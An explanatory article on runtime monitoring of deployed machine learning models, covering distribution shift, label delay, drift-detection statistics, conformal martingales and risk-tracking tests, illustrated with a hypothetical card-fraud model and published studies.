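# Runtime monitoring of deployed machine learning systems: drift, calibration, anomalies and faults

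## What runtime monitoring is and why deployed models need it

Runtime monitoring means collecting evidence from a machine learning system while it is in use and using that evidence to decide whether its output is still reliable. A machine learning model is a function whose parameters have been fitted to past data. For example, a fraud model takes the details of a payment and returns a probability of fraud. Developers test the model before release on data they already have. After release, the customers, the shops, the fraudsters and the software that feeds the model keep changing, while the model's parameters stay fixed. A monitor is a component that reads signals from the running system and raises an alarm when a stated condition fails.

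A hypothetical payment company uses a model to score 10,000 card payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. The model flags 200 payments, and 80 of those flags are correct. Its recall, the share of all fraud that it catches, is 80%, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 40%. The other 120 flags fall on honest customers, and 20 fraudulent payments go through. The company learns which payments were fraudulent only after 60 days, once cardholders have disputed them, so it can count yesterday's flags but can't yet compute yesterday's recall.

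### The model and the system around it

The model is only one layer of what the company runs. A data pipeline gathers raw records and computes the model's inputs, such as the number of payments a card has made in the past hour. The model turns those inputs into a score. Serving software receives requests, runs the model and returns the score. An application then acts on the score, for instance by blocking every payment that scores above a cut-off. An error in any of these layers can lead to a wrong decision for the customer, even when nothing is wrong with the model.

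*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Faulty data was the dominant kind of failure and came up in six of the seven sessions. One team took a few months to notice that a filter in its pipeline was excluding a quarter of its data. A participant from another team described mistaken settings in the rules that turn scores into actions, where the change is technically valid and the system behaves normally but the action is wrong.

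Engineers usually monitor software for uptime (whether the service responds), latency (how long a response takes) and error messages. These checks cover only whether and how quickly an answer arrives. A score of 0.02 for an obvious fraud arrives as fast as a correct score would, so a system can stay available while its predictions deteriorate, as Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats "does it still work as intended?" and "is the service consistent?" as separate questions. Operational checks do sometimes catch a data fault by luck. One of the teams that Leest and colleagues interviewed saw a sharp fall in the number of predictions per unit of time and traced it to an input that was arriving empty. If the input had contained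 wrong values instead, the number of predictions might well have stayed normal.

A deployed system can also get faster while its output gets worse. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI developer Anthropic, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten long waits, which could only have looked like an improvement on a latency chart. It had also tried to make idle sessions resume faster by clearing their old reasoning once, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn. Finally, an added instruction to keep answers short made the code worse. The layer that runs the model was unaffected, and the company's internal use and evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem.

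### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Write x for the inputs of a payment and y for the correct answer, fraud or honest. The joint distribution of the two factorises in two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the mix of payments, p(y | x) is the chance of fraud for a payment with given inputs, p(y) is the overall fraud rate, and p(x | y) is what fraudulent and honest payments look like. The kinds of shift differ in which of these distributions changes.

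Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. For example, the company's customers buy more electronics from foreign shops before the holidays, but such a purchase is as likely to be fraud as it was in spring. The model may still do worse if its training data contained few of these purchases.

Under label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. For example, a leak of card numbers might double fraud from 100 to 200 payments a day, while thieves make the same kinds of purchases as before. The model still catches 80% of fraud, now 160 payments, and raises about 119 false flags, so its precision rises from 40% to 57%. But its predicted probabilities are now too low. By Bayes' rule, a payment that used to have a 10% chance of being fraud now has about an 18% chance.

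Concept drift is a change in p(y | x), the relation between input and correct answer. When the thieves switch from electronics to small grocery purchases, a kind of payment that the model learned to treat as safe becomes risky. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, describes concept drift as perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because p(y | x) is what a model tries to estimate.

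Label shift also changes p(y | x), as the step from 10% to 18% shows, so a change in p(y | x) alone does not identify concept drift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) therefore requires both p(y | x) and p(x | y) to change under concept drift. Real shifts are often mixtures. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, analyses a kind of shift that arises when covariate and label shift follow one another, and notes the criticism that assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is not enough for common tasks.

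Without labels, it can be impossible to tell which shift has happened. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift. Suppose that 1,000 of the payment company's daily payments are foreign electronics purchases, and that these include 55 of the day's 100 frauds. One day the company sees 1,100 such purchases, with total volume unchanged. Either shift could explain the increase. If it is covariate shift, honest shopping habits have changed but the fraud rate within each group has not, and the day contains about 105 frauds. If it is label shift, fraud has become more common while thieves and honest customers each shop as before, and the day contains 320 frauds.

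Concept drift can be even harder to detect. Suppose fraud among the other 9,000 payments doubles from 45 to 90 while the mix of payments stays the same. If the model misses all the additional fraud, its recall falls from 80% to 55%, but it still flags 200 payments a day. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that until the labels are known, concept drift is detectable only when p(x) changes along with p(y | x). Fraudsters have good reason to avoid changing p(x), and because only 1% of payments are fraudulent, even a complete change in their habits barely alters the overall mix.

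### Label delay

Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of the correct answer. The invented 60-day delay is fairly long for card fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that, in a real system, 1% of fraudulent cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day and a large majority within a week to ten days. Delays are far longer in other fields. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives months to years for insurance claims.

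With a 60-day label delay, the payment company always has 600,000 unlabeled payments. If recall drops to 55%, as above, the model misses 45 more frauds a day, or 2,700 before the labels from the first day of the drop arrive.

Performance estimates also depend on which labels arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes estimates that are merely out of date from those that are biased. An estimate from the available labels is merely out of date when the delay and the choice of labels are unrelated to the model or the answer, and biased when they depend on either. A company that blocks every flagged payment creates this dependence, since a blocked payment never leads to a dispute. Some teams in Leest and colleagues' focus groups avoid it by scoring a small share of traffic without acting on the scores, though others could not do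 so because of regulation or business risk.

### The monitoring loop

Whatever the signal, a monitor goes through the same steps. For the number of flags per day they look like this:

1. State the expected behaviour. The company expects about 200 flags a day.
2. Choose reference data, the sample that represents normal conditions. Four ordinary weeks after launch give 280,000 payments. If those weeks contain a holiday peak or an undiscovered fault, the monitor will treat it as normal.
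3. Collect signals from the running system: flags, scores, the share of empty fields in each input and, later, labels.
4. Compute a statistic, a single number that summarises the signal. Here it is today's count minus the reference average.
5. Compare the statistic with a threshold. If each payment independently has a 2% chance of a flag, the daily count has a standard deviation of 14. A threshold of three standard deviations accepts anything from 158 to 242.
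6. Raise an alarm when the statistic crosses the threshold, and send it to someone who can act.
7. Respond. Depending on the cause, the company repairs the pipeline, undoes a software release, retrains the model or switches to a fallback, a simpler or safer mode of operation.

A monitoring alarm does not identify the cause of a problem. One team in the study by Leest and colleagues knows that about 5% of its cases should be positive. It takes a sudden jump to 20% as a clear sign that something is wrong with either the population or the model, but someone still has to find out which.

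### False alarms, missed changes and detection delay

A false alarm is an alarm when nothing has changed. A missed change is a change that raises no alarm while an alarm would still be useful, and detection delay is the time between a change and the alarm it causes. The threshold governs all of them together. Suppose a fault raises the payment company's average from 200 flags a day to 221, or one and a half standard deviations. Treating the daily counts as independent and normally distributed gives:

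| Range of counts without an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average detection delay | Chance of no alarm in the first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172 to 228 | 22 days | 3 days | 8% |
| 158 to 242 | 370 days | 15 days | 62% |

The wider range nearly eliminates false alarms, but it also means the company will probably miss the fault for at least a week. Real counts also depend on the day of the week, so they vary more than the counts in this calculation.

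Better statistics soften the trade-off. The rule in the table judges each day by itself, while the CUSUM procedure adds up evidence over successive observations, so many slightly high days can together trigger an alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the procedure with a simulated sequence whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations, with a standard deviation of 1. The change is invisible to the eye, but with a threshold of 2 the procedure detects it 60 observations after it occurs. With a threshold of 1 it would react faster, but it raises a false alarm at observation 112.

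There is also a limit that no procedure can beat. If α is the permitted rate of false alarms, then as α becomes small the best achievable average delay approaches

|log α| / D

where D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how strongly a single observation tells the new distribution from the old one on average. For the rise to 221 flags, D is about 1.1. With one false alarm per 370 days the formula gives a delay of roughly five days, against 15 for the rule in the table. This is only a rough guide, since the formula is exact only in the limit and assumes that the company knows the size of the rise in advance. The logarithm is good news: allowing one false alarm in ten years rather than one a year costs only about two more days. Small changes are the expensive ones. Halve the rise and D falls to a quarter, so the delay becomes about three weeks.

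False alarms also increase with the number of monitors. If the company watches 200 independent signals, each with one false alarm per 370 days, it gets a false alarm about every other day. Practitioners described the same problem to Leest and colleagues. One team now treats a shift as relevant only when several signals move together, such as the share of empty values in an input and the distribution of predictions. This reduces false alarms but may miss a fault that shows in only one signal.

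A small fault in a deployed model can go unnoticed for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that, from 5 August 2025, sent about 0.8% of requests for one of its Claude language models to the wrong kind of server. The first complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback, and the company's evaluations did not detect the degradation. It did not investigate until late August. A routine load-balancing change then made the error far more common, and in the worst hour of 31 August it affected 16% of requests to that model. The company deployed a fix on 4 September.

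### Functions that suffer without monitoring

Without monitoring, the company cannot tell when its model needs adaptation, meaning an update to suit new conditions, or whether the last update helped. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, worsens unnoticed. After a card leak, for example, the company still sets its cut-off as if a score of 10% meant a 10% chance of fraud. Fault tolerance also fails, because a fallback is useless if nobody detects the fault that should trigger it. Anomaly detection, the search for individual inputs unlike those the model was built to handle, still compares new payments with an outdated standard of what is normal. It therefore flags legitimate payments of new kinds and misses fraud that resembles last year's ordinary payments.

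## Detecting changes in the incoming data

Until labels arrive, the payment company has to detect changes mainly from the payments themselves. It can compare their features, or the model's scores for them, with reference data. Batch tests compare two samples, such as yesterday's payments and an ordinary day's. Stream detectors update a running statistic after every observation.

### Comparing one feature

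The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test works on a single numeric feature, such as the payment amount. Let F_ref(z) be the share of reference payments with an amount of at most z, and F_new(z) the same share among new payments. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

With n payments in each sample, the test at the 5% level raises an alarm when D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). The level is the probability of a false alarm, so about one comparison in twenty raises an alarm even when nothing has changed.

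Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI) instead. It divides the feature into bands and compares the share of reference data in each band, p_i, with the share of new data, q_i:

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) × ln(q_i / p_i)

The population stability index is zero when the old and new data have identical shares in every bin, and it has no upper limit. It equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence from old to new plus the divergence from new to old. Its warning levels are rules of thumb that vary between sources. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, treats values below 0.1 as a very slight change and those above 0.2 as a significant change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives 0.25 as the usual threshold for a substantial change.

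Suppose payment amounts shift towards the high end:

| Amount | Reference share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The PSI is about 0.06, below the lowest warning level. If amounts within each band are distributed as before, the KS statistic is 0.10. With 10,000 payments in each sample, the critical value is 0.019, so the KS test clearly rejects the hypothesis that the distribution of amounts has not changed.

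The two results are consistent, because the KS test checks whether chance could explain the difference, while the PSI cut-off checks whether the difference is large. Statistical significance depends heavily on sample size. With 300 payments in each sample, the critical value would be 0.11 and the same ten-point gap would not be significant. With a million payments in each, even a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be significant.

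A fixed PSI cut-off has the opposite weakness, because it ignores sample size. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) turns PSI into a statistical test. For two samples of n observations each and B bands, the test rejects the hypothesis of no change when PSI exceeds 2/n times the critical value of a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. For the payments above, that threshold is 0.0012, about a fiftieth of the observed value. But if the company compared samples of 100 payments in ten bands, the threshold would be 0.34. PSI would average around 0.18 with no change in the data, so a warning level of 0.1 would usually give a false alarm.

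Nearly empty bands are another problem because they can inflate PSI. If a band held 0.01% of the reference payments and now holds 2%, it adds 0.105 to PSI, which is enough to trigger a warning by itself. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) compares PSI with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which avoids such large jumps because it can't exceed ln 2, but is also less sensitive to real shifts.

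It therefore makes sense to decide first how large a change must be to matter, and then to collect enough data to detect a change of that size. Finding out whether the change makes the model's decisions worse requires the tests of harm in the next section, because neither statistic measures this.

### Testing many features

A fraud model may have 200 features. If the company tests each one for drift daily at the 5% level, it gets ten false alarms a day on average. Correlation between features doesn't change that average, but it makes the false alarms arrive in clusters.

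The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each feature then gets a level of 0.025%, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%. With 10,000 payments per sample, this raises the critical KS gap only from 0.019 to 0.030, so the ten-point shift in amounts remains easy to detect. An average year may still have up to 18 days with false alarms.

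Testing features separately can also miss a change in how they combine. Suppose large payments move from electronics shops to grocers while small payments move the other way. If the overall shares of large payments and grocery payments stay constant, no single-feature test will detect the change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features jointly. It uses a kernel, a function that returns a number near 1 for two similar payments and near 0 for two very different ones. The statistic is the average similarity between pairs of reference payments, plus the average similarity between pairs of new payments, minus twice the average similarity between a reference payment and a new one. If the data have not changed, these terms roughly cancel. The company reshuffles the payments between the two samples many times and recomputes the statistic each time to find out how large a value chance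 alone can produce. Computing time grows with the square of the sample size, and two samples of 10,000 payments contain about 200 million pairs.

A domain classifier is another way to compare all features together. The company labels reference payments "old" and recent payments "new", trains a classifier on half of them and measures its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than chance. In the example with three amount bands, the best classifier that uses only the band reaches 55%. On 10,000 held-out payments, half old and half new, 55% is ten standard deviations above chance, but on 100 it is only one. An analyst can also look at the payments the classifier most confidently labels "new" for examples of what has changed.

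The company has to leave out features that always increase with time, such as a transaction number. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) notes that these features separate any two periods perfectly, even when customer behavior has not changed.

### Early evidence on high-dimensional data

There was little agreement on which tests to use for high-dimensional data such as images when Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared them in *Failing Loudly*. They reduced each image to a few numbers, then applied a two-sample test to those numbers. The reductions included principal components, random projections, autoencoders (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it) and the outputs of an ordinary image classifier. For most representations they tried both MMD and separate KS tests with a Bonferroni correction. They also tested a domain classifier.

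The main experiments used handwritten digits from MNIST and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. The researchers added noise, rotated and shifted images, removed examples of one class and created adversarial images, which contain small alterations designed to fool a classifier. They varied the severity of each change, the share of affected images and the number of test images, from 10 to 10,000.

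KS tests on the classifier's output probabilities did best overall. They detected 47% of the simulated shifts with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The best MMD variant reached 61% with 1,000 images. The domain classifier detected only 21% with 100 images but 67% with 10,000. The best method detected more than half of the large shifts with 20 images but needed 10,000 to detect more than half of the small ones.

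This is convenient for the payment company, which can test the scores it already has for every payment without training anything new. But compression loses information, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct a shift that leaves the compressed data unchanged. They don't offer their method as a defence against adversaries. Fraudsters are adversaries, so good results on noisy photographs may not carry over to them.

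The study also found real but harmless shifts. The standard MNIST training and test sets differ, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. In another dataset, the tests detected a change in the angle from which objects were photographed, but the classifier remained as accurate as before.

### Detectors for data streams

The CUSUM procedure, mentioned earlier, keeps its accumulated evidence in a single sum S. To detect an increase, it updates S after each observation x_t:

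S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

Here μ is the expected value and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. For the payment company, μ is 200 flags a day, k is 10.5 (half the suspected rise from 200 to 221), and h is set to 47. If the company sees 221, 225, 214, 228 and 222 flags on successive days, S is 10.5, 25, 28.5, 46 and 57.5, so the detector raises an alarm on the fifth day. All five counts are within the range of 158 to 242 that the earlier daily rule accepts. With a second sum to detect decreases, the procedure gives about one false alarm a year, as the daily rule does, but takes about a third as long to detect the rise.

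The Page–Hinkley test is closely related to CUSUM. As Wang et al. (2025) describe it in *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression*, the test adds up deviations from the running average, less a permitted difference, and signals drift when the total exceeds a threshold. Because it measures deviations from the running average, it needs no fixed expected value.

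The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks a model's error rate, so it needs labels. After t predictions with error rate p_t, the standard deviation of that rate is s_t = √(p_t(1 − p_t)/t). DDM remembers the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_t + s_t was lowest, and signals drift when

p_t + s_t > p_min + 3 × s_min

The fraud model normally makes 140 errors per 10,000 payments, counting both false flags and missed frauds. The concept drift in the earlier example adds 45 missed frauds a day, which raises the figure to 185. DDM would need between four and five days of the new labels to signal drift after 60 stable days, and about two weeks after 600 stable days, because a longer stable history dilutes the new errors. The 60-day label delay adds to both detection times.

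Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN) addresses this dilution. It keeps a window of recent values and repeatedly checks whether the window can be split into an older and a newer part with clearly different averages. If so, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change. A related detector, KSWIN, uses KS tests to compare recent and earlier values within a sliding window.

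| Detector | What it tracks | Labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, Page–Hinkley | Accumulated deviations of any number | Only if the number is the model's error |
| DDM | The model's error rate | Yes |
| ADWIN | The average of recent values | Only if the values are errors |
| KSWIN | The distribution of recent values | Only if the values are errors |

### Comparisons of drift detectors

Recent benchmarks give conflicting results about which detector to use. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 methods on seven real datasets. It shuffled each dataset to remove existing drift, then introduced a change at a random point, so the exact time of the change was known. It tuned each detector on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent errors with earlier ones, gave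 the most consistent results. Page–Hinkley was among the worst methods in nearly every condition, even after tuning. Gradual changes were harder to detect than abrupt ones.

Page–Hinkley looks much better in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026), which tested ten detectors on 16 datasets. It was slow but raised few false alarms, which gave it a competitive overall score. ADWIN found the most changes but raised more false alarms. The two benchmarks used different models, datasets and scoring rules, and Iovine and colleagues left every detector at its default settings, so the disagreement is hard to attribute to a single cause.

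Changing only the model can reverse a ranking of drift detectors. On one artificial dataset with gradual drift, Iovine and colleagues ran the same detectors on the errors of different classifiers. With a naive Bayes classifier, DDM averaged about 238,000 observations between false alarms and had the best combined score of the three detectors shown. With a decision tree, it averaged about 1,400 and had the worst score. The payment company would learn more from inserting artificial changes into its own past payments and testing the candidate detectors on its own model than from such a ranking.

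These benchmarks also supply each label immediately after the prediction. Oda measured the effect of late labels on a detector he designed. With immediate labels, it detected concept drift 1,300 observations after the change. Delaying the labels by 1,000 and 2,000 observations delayed detection by the same amounts, to 2,300 and 3,300 observations after the change.

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) makes the more basic criticism that the drift a detector reports depends on which stretches of data it compares. Suppose the average payment rises steadily from 50 to 60 euros over ten weeks. Comparing the first five weeks with the last five gives averages of 52.5 and 57.5, neither of which describes the start or the end of the period. In practice nobody knows the true times of change, so a company usually can't check whether an alarm was correct.

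They also question whether detectors improve predictions. On 11 data streams, they compared models with built-in drift detection against ordinary random forests, which combine many decision trees, retrained at regular intervals. When all models updated on the same schedule, the most accurate model on every stream was an ordinary forest, trained either on all past data or on only the latest batch, depending on the stream. This is good evidence against using a detector only to schedule retraining, but weaker evidence against monitoring, since regular retraining doesn't repair a broken data pipeline and may even fit the model to the faulty data.

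### Tests that allow continuous checking

Repeating an ordinary test also makes a false alarm more likely. If the company runs one independent test a day at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm within 60 unchanged days is 95%. An anytime-valid test keeps the false-alarm probability below a chosen limit however often the company checks the data. Conformal test martingales do this by turning the data into a sequence of bets.

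The first step is to give each payment a nonconformity score, a number that measures how unusual it is. This might be its distance from the most similar reference payments or, once labels arrive, the error of the model's prediction. The conformal p-value of a new payment is its rank among the scores:

p = (number of higher scores + u × number of equal scores) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of earlier payments, the count of equal scores includes the new score itself, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 20 of 999 earlier payments have higher scores, p lies between 0.020 and 0.021.

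The method assumes exchangeability, which means every ordering of the payments is equally likely. Independent payments from one fixed distribution satisfy this assumption. The p-values are then independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. After a change, unusual payments become more common and small p-values accumulate.

An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against exchangeability. Before each payment she picks a bet, and the next p-value then multiplies her wealth by a factor h(p). Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use

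h(p) = 1 + ε × (p − 0.5), with ε equal to −1, 0 or 1

With ε = −1 she bets on small p-values. A p-value of 0.02 multiplies her wealth by 1.48, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. As long as the data are exchangeable, the factor averages exactly 1 whichever bet she picks, so her expected wealth after the next payment equals her present wealth. A process with this property is a martingale. Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone can make her rich:

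P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

If the alarm is set to go off when the bettor's wealth reaches 100, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, even if the company checks after every payment for years. The test can still detect a change quickly. Suppose that after a change all p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. If the bettor keeps betting on small values, her wealth typically grows by about 24% per payment and rises a hundredfold after around 21 payments. A change that affects one payment in a hundred takes far longer to detect.

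This guarantee can delay detection, because the bettor may have lost money before the change and must first win it back. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure reduces the delay by adding up the gains of bettors who started at each earlier moment. However, it doesn't limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It guarantees only that the average time to the first one is at least c observations. Prinster and colleagues set c to 20,000 in their experiments. The payment company would reach that number in two days, so it would need c = 3.65 million to guarantee an average of at least a year before the first false alarm.

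### Monitoring through harmless shifts

Real payments are rarely exchangeable, because people buy different things at weekends and before holidays. A standard conformal martingale therefore eventually raises an alarm over ordinary shopping habits. The alarm is correct, since the data have changed, but the company can do little with it.

The WATCH method adapts to covariate shift by reweighting the reference payments. If foreign electronics purchases rise from 10% to 20% of all payments, each such purchase in the reference data gets a relative weight of 2, and every other payment gets 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The weighted reference data then have the same mix as the new payments. WATCH replaces the simple rank in the p-value with a weighted one, and the bettor now bets against the hypothesis that the relation between input and correct answer is unchanged and the estimated weights are right.

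WATCH runs two martingales side by side. One uses only the inputs and starts the weighting when it detects a change. The other uses prediction errors and determines whether WATCH raises an alarm. If only the input martingale detects a change, the shift is probably benign. If both do, the inputs have probably moved too far for the weights to correct. If only the error martingale does, WATCH diagnoses concept drift.

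In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues monitored a model on 3,000 records from a survey of medical spending and introduced a harmless covariate shift after the 500th. A standard conformal martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, while the weighted one adapted to the shift and raised none. The weighted martingales needed 116 to 190 observations on average to detect harmful concept shifts on three datasets, compared with 537 to 803 for an earlier anytime-valid method that tracks the model's losses directly.

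The Shiryaev–Roberts version had a smaller advantage over a comparable earlier method, and no advantage on bicycle-rental data. Early versions of the paper omitted an assumption that the central theorem needs about how new data may depend on the order of past data. Prinster and colleagues have since added the assumption, which holds automatically in the covariate-shift setting they tested.

Oda re-implemented WATCH and compared it with his own detector on artificial data streams. WATCH detected sharp changes within 34 to 51 observations, far faster than his method. But when he set its threshold to avoid false alarms, it missed three of five weaker concept changes. It also raised alarms on two of five unchanged streams at every threshold he tried. He attributes this instability to the estimated weights. These are small experiments by the developer of a rival method, but the limit that Ville's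 inequality places on false alarms does depend on accurate weights.

The error martingale also needs labels, so at the payment company it would run 60 days behind, while the input martingale could work immediately. A later section covers research that applies martingales to models that keep adapting in use.

### Why input tests miss pure concept drift

Suppose fraudsters switch from large payments to small ones, while the total number of payments in each band stays the same:

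| Amount | Payments a day | Fraud before | Fraud after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 10 | 70 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 20 | 20 |
| High | 2,000 | 70 | 10 |

The chance that a low payment is fraudulent rises from 0.2% to 1.4%, and the chance for a high payment falls from 3.5% to 0.5%. A model that learned to score high payments as riskier than low ones now ranks them in the wrong order. But the bands still hold 50%, 30% and 20% of payments. If the joint distribution of all the features is also unchanged, the PSI and the KS gap are zero apart from sampling noise, MMD finds no difference, and a domain classifier does no better than chance. More data won't help these tests detect the change. Testing the model's scores won't help either, because a fixed model given the same distribution of inputs produces the same distribution of scores.

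The example assumes that honest customers exactly offset the fraudsters' move. Without that offset, 60 payments a day would move from the high band to the low one, and the shares would become 50.6%, 30% and 19.4%. The KS gap would be 0.006 and the PSI 0.0003, both far too small for the tests to distinguish from chance with 10,000 payments per sample.

Experiments confirm that detectors that use only the inputs can miss changes in the relation between input and answer. When Oda changed only this relation, an input-only domain classifier missed every change. In the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues, the input-based version of the ABCD detector ranked first at detecting abruptly rearranged features but close to last at detecting swapped labels.

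### The case for monitoring context

Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* that input tests focus on the wrong thing. They say models fail because the surrounding system no longer matches the assumptions made in training, not merely because the input data look statistically unusual. Many shifts are harmless, and some failures cause no detectable shift.

In one example, a drift alarm goes off for a model that predicts which customers a website will lose, because page visits by younger users have suddenly dropped. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily changed the traffic, in which case the company can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or an unnoticed change in the data format may have corrupted the input, in which case someone has to repair the pipeline.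 The alarm is the same in all three cases, so an engineer needs error logs, a calendar of campaigns and news about the market to tell them apart.

This objection is a convincing reason not to treat an alarm as a diagnosis. The harmless shifts in *Failing Loudly* support it, as does the fraud example, where the failure barely changes the inputs. Context also helps to set thresholds. Leest and colleagues report that without domain knowledge, two-sample tests raise too many alarms and engineers suffer from alert fatigue.

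Input tests are still useful because they give early warning and need no labels. If a software update empties a field that the fraud model relies on, a simple test can raise an alarm the same day, while the disputes that reveal the missed fraud take 60 days to arrive. An input test can also react to a cause that nobody thought to record, whereas a campaign calendar helps only if the marketing team keeps it up to date. In the website example, a drift alarm prompted the engineers to investigate, and they then used the context to decide where to look.

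## Estimating performance when labels are late or missing

Tests on the inputs can prompt an investigation, but they don't measure how well the model is doing. To measure that, the company has to estimate the model's risk, which is its expected loss on current payments. The loss is the penalty the company chooses for a wrong prediction. In the first calculations below, flagging an honest customer has a loss of 1 and flagging a fraud has a loss of 0, so the normal risk is 60%. Estimating the risk with labels is mostly a matter of waiting for them and counting the errors, but any method that works without labels has to assume something about how the data have changed.

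### A sequential test for higher risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore harmless shifts and raise an alarm only when risk has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. Their test compares two bounds:

- U is an upper bound on the source risk, meaning the model's risk under normal conditions. The company computes it once from labeled reference data.
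- L_t is a lower bound on the running risk, the average expected loss over the first t predictions since monitoring began. The company recomputes it as labels arrive.

With a tolerance of ε, the test raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε

The lower bound L_t comes from a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that all hold simultaneously with a stated probability. Suppose the upper bound U is too low with probability at most δ_S, and L_t is ever too high with probability at most δ_T. If the running risk never exceeds the source risk by more than ε, an alarm can occur only when at least one of these bounds is wrong. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T, however often the company checks.

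The guarantee requires a loss with a known maximum, reference data drawn independently from one distribution, and new observations that are independent of each other. The distribution of the new observations may change at any time and in any way, so the test covers concept drift as well as covariate and label shift. Independence is doubtful for card fraud, since a thief who uses one stolen card ten times produces ten related payments. The labeled predictions must also be a fair sample of all predictions.

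The detection delay depends on how much data the bounds need. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound for a sample size fixed in advance. With n independent losses between 0 and 1, the true risk is at least the observed average minus w, except with probability δ, where

w = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For a margin of 5 percentage points and δ = 5%, n is ln 20 / (2 × 0.05²), or about 600 labeled flags. The company raises that many in three days. But the labels arrive 60 days late, so an alarm comes near day 63, after 12,600 flags under the new conditions. (This assumes that the company doesn't block flagged payments, so they get labels like any others.)

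The rise also has to be fairly large. Four weeks of reference data contain 5,600 flags, which puts U at 61.6%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the threshold is 66.6%, so the test raises an alarm only if at least about 72% of the 600 flags are false.

Hoeffding's bound, like the ordinary tests in the previous section, is valid for only one look at the data. A bound that remains valid over repeated looks needs a wider margin at each one. With one of the confidence sequences that Podkopaev and Ramdas describe, a margin of 5 points takes about 1,400 flags instead of 600. Collecting those flags takes seven days, so the alarm comes near day 67. The extra four days matter little beside the 60-day label delay. For losses that vary little, such as the fraud model's overall error rate of 1.4%, bounds that adapt to the variance are much narrower than Hoeffding's.

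More seriously, the running risk averages over the whole period since monitoring began. Suppose the share of false flags rises from 60% to 75% after 100 normal days. Even with no margin for sampling error, the running average takes another 79 days to pass 66.6%. One remedy is to start a new test at every observation and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. As with the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, the guarantee then covers only the average time to the first false alarm, which is at least 1/δ observations. Guaranteeing an average of at least a year, or 73,000 flags, requires a δ of 1/73,000. A Hoeffding bound of a given width then needs nearly four times as much data as at δ = 5%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another detector for the same purpose, whose expected delay is shorter for larger rises in risk.

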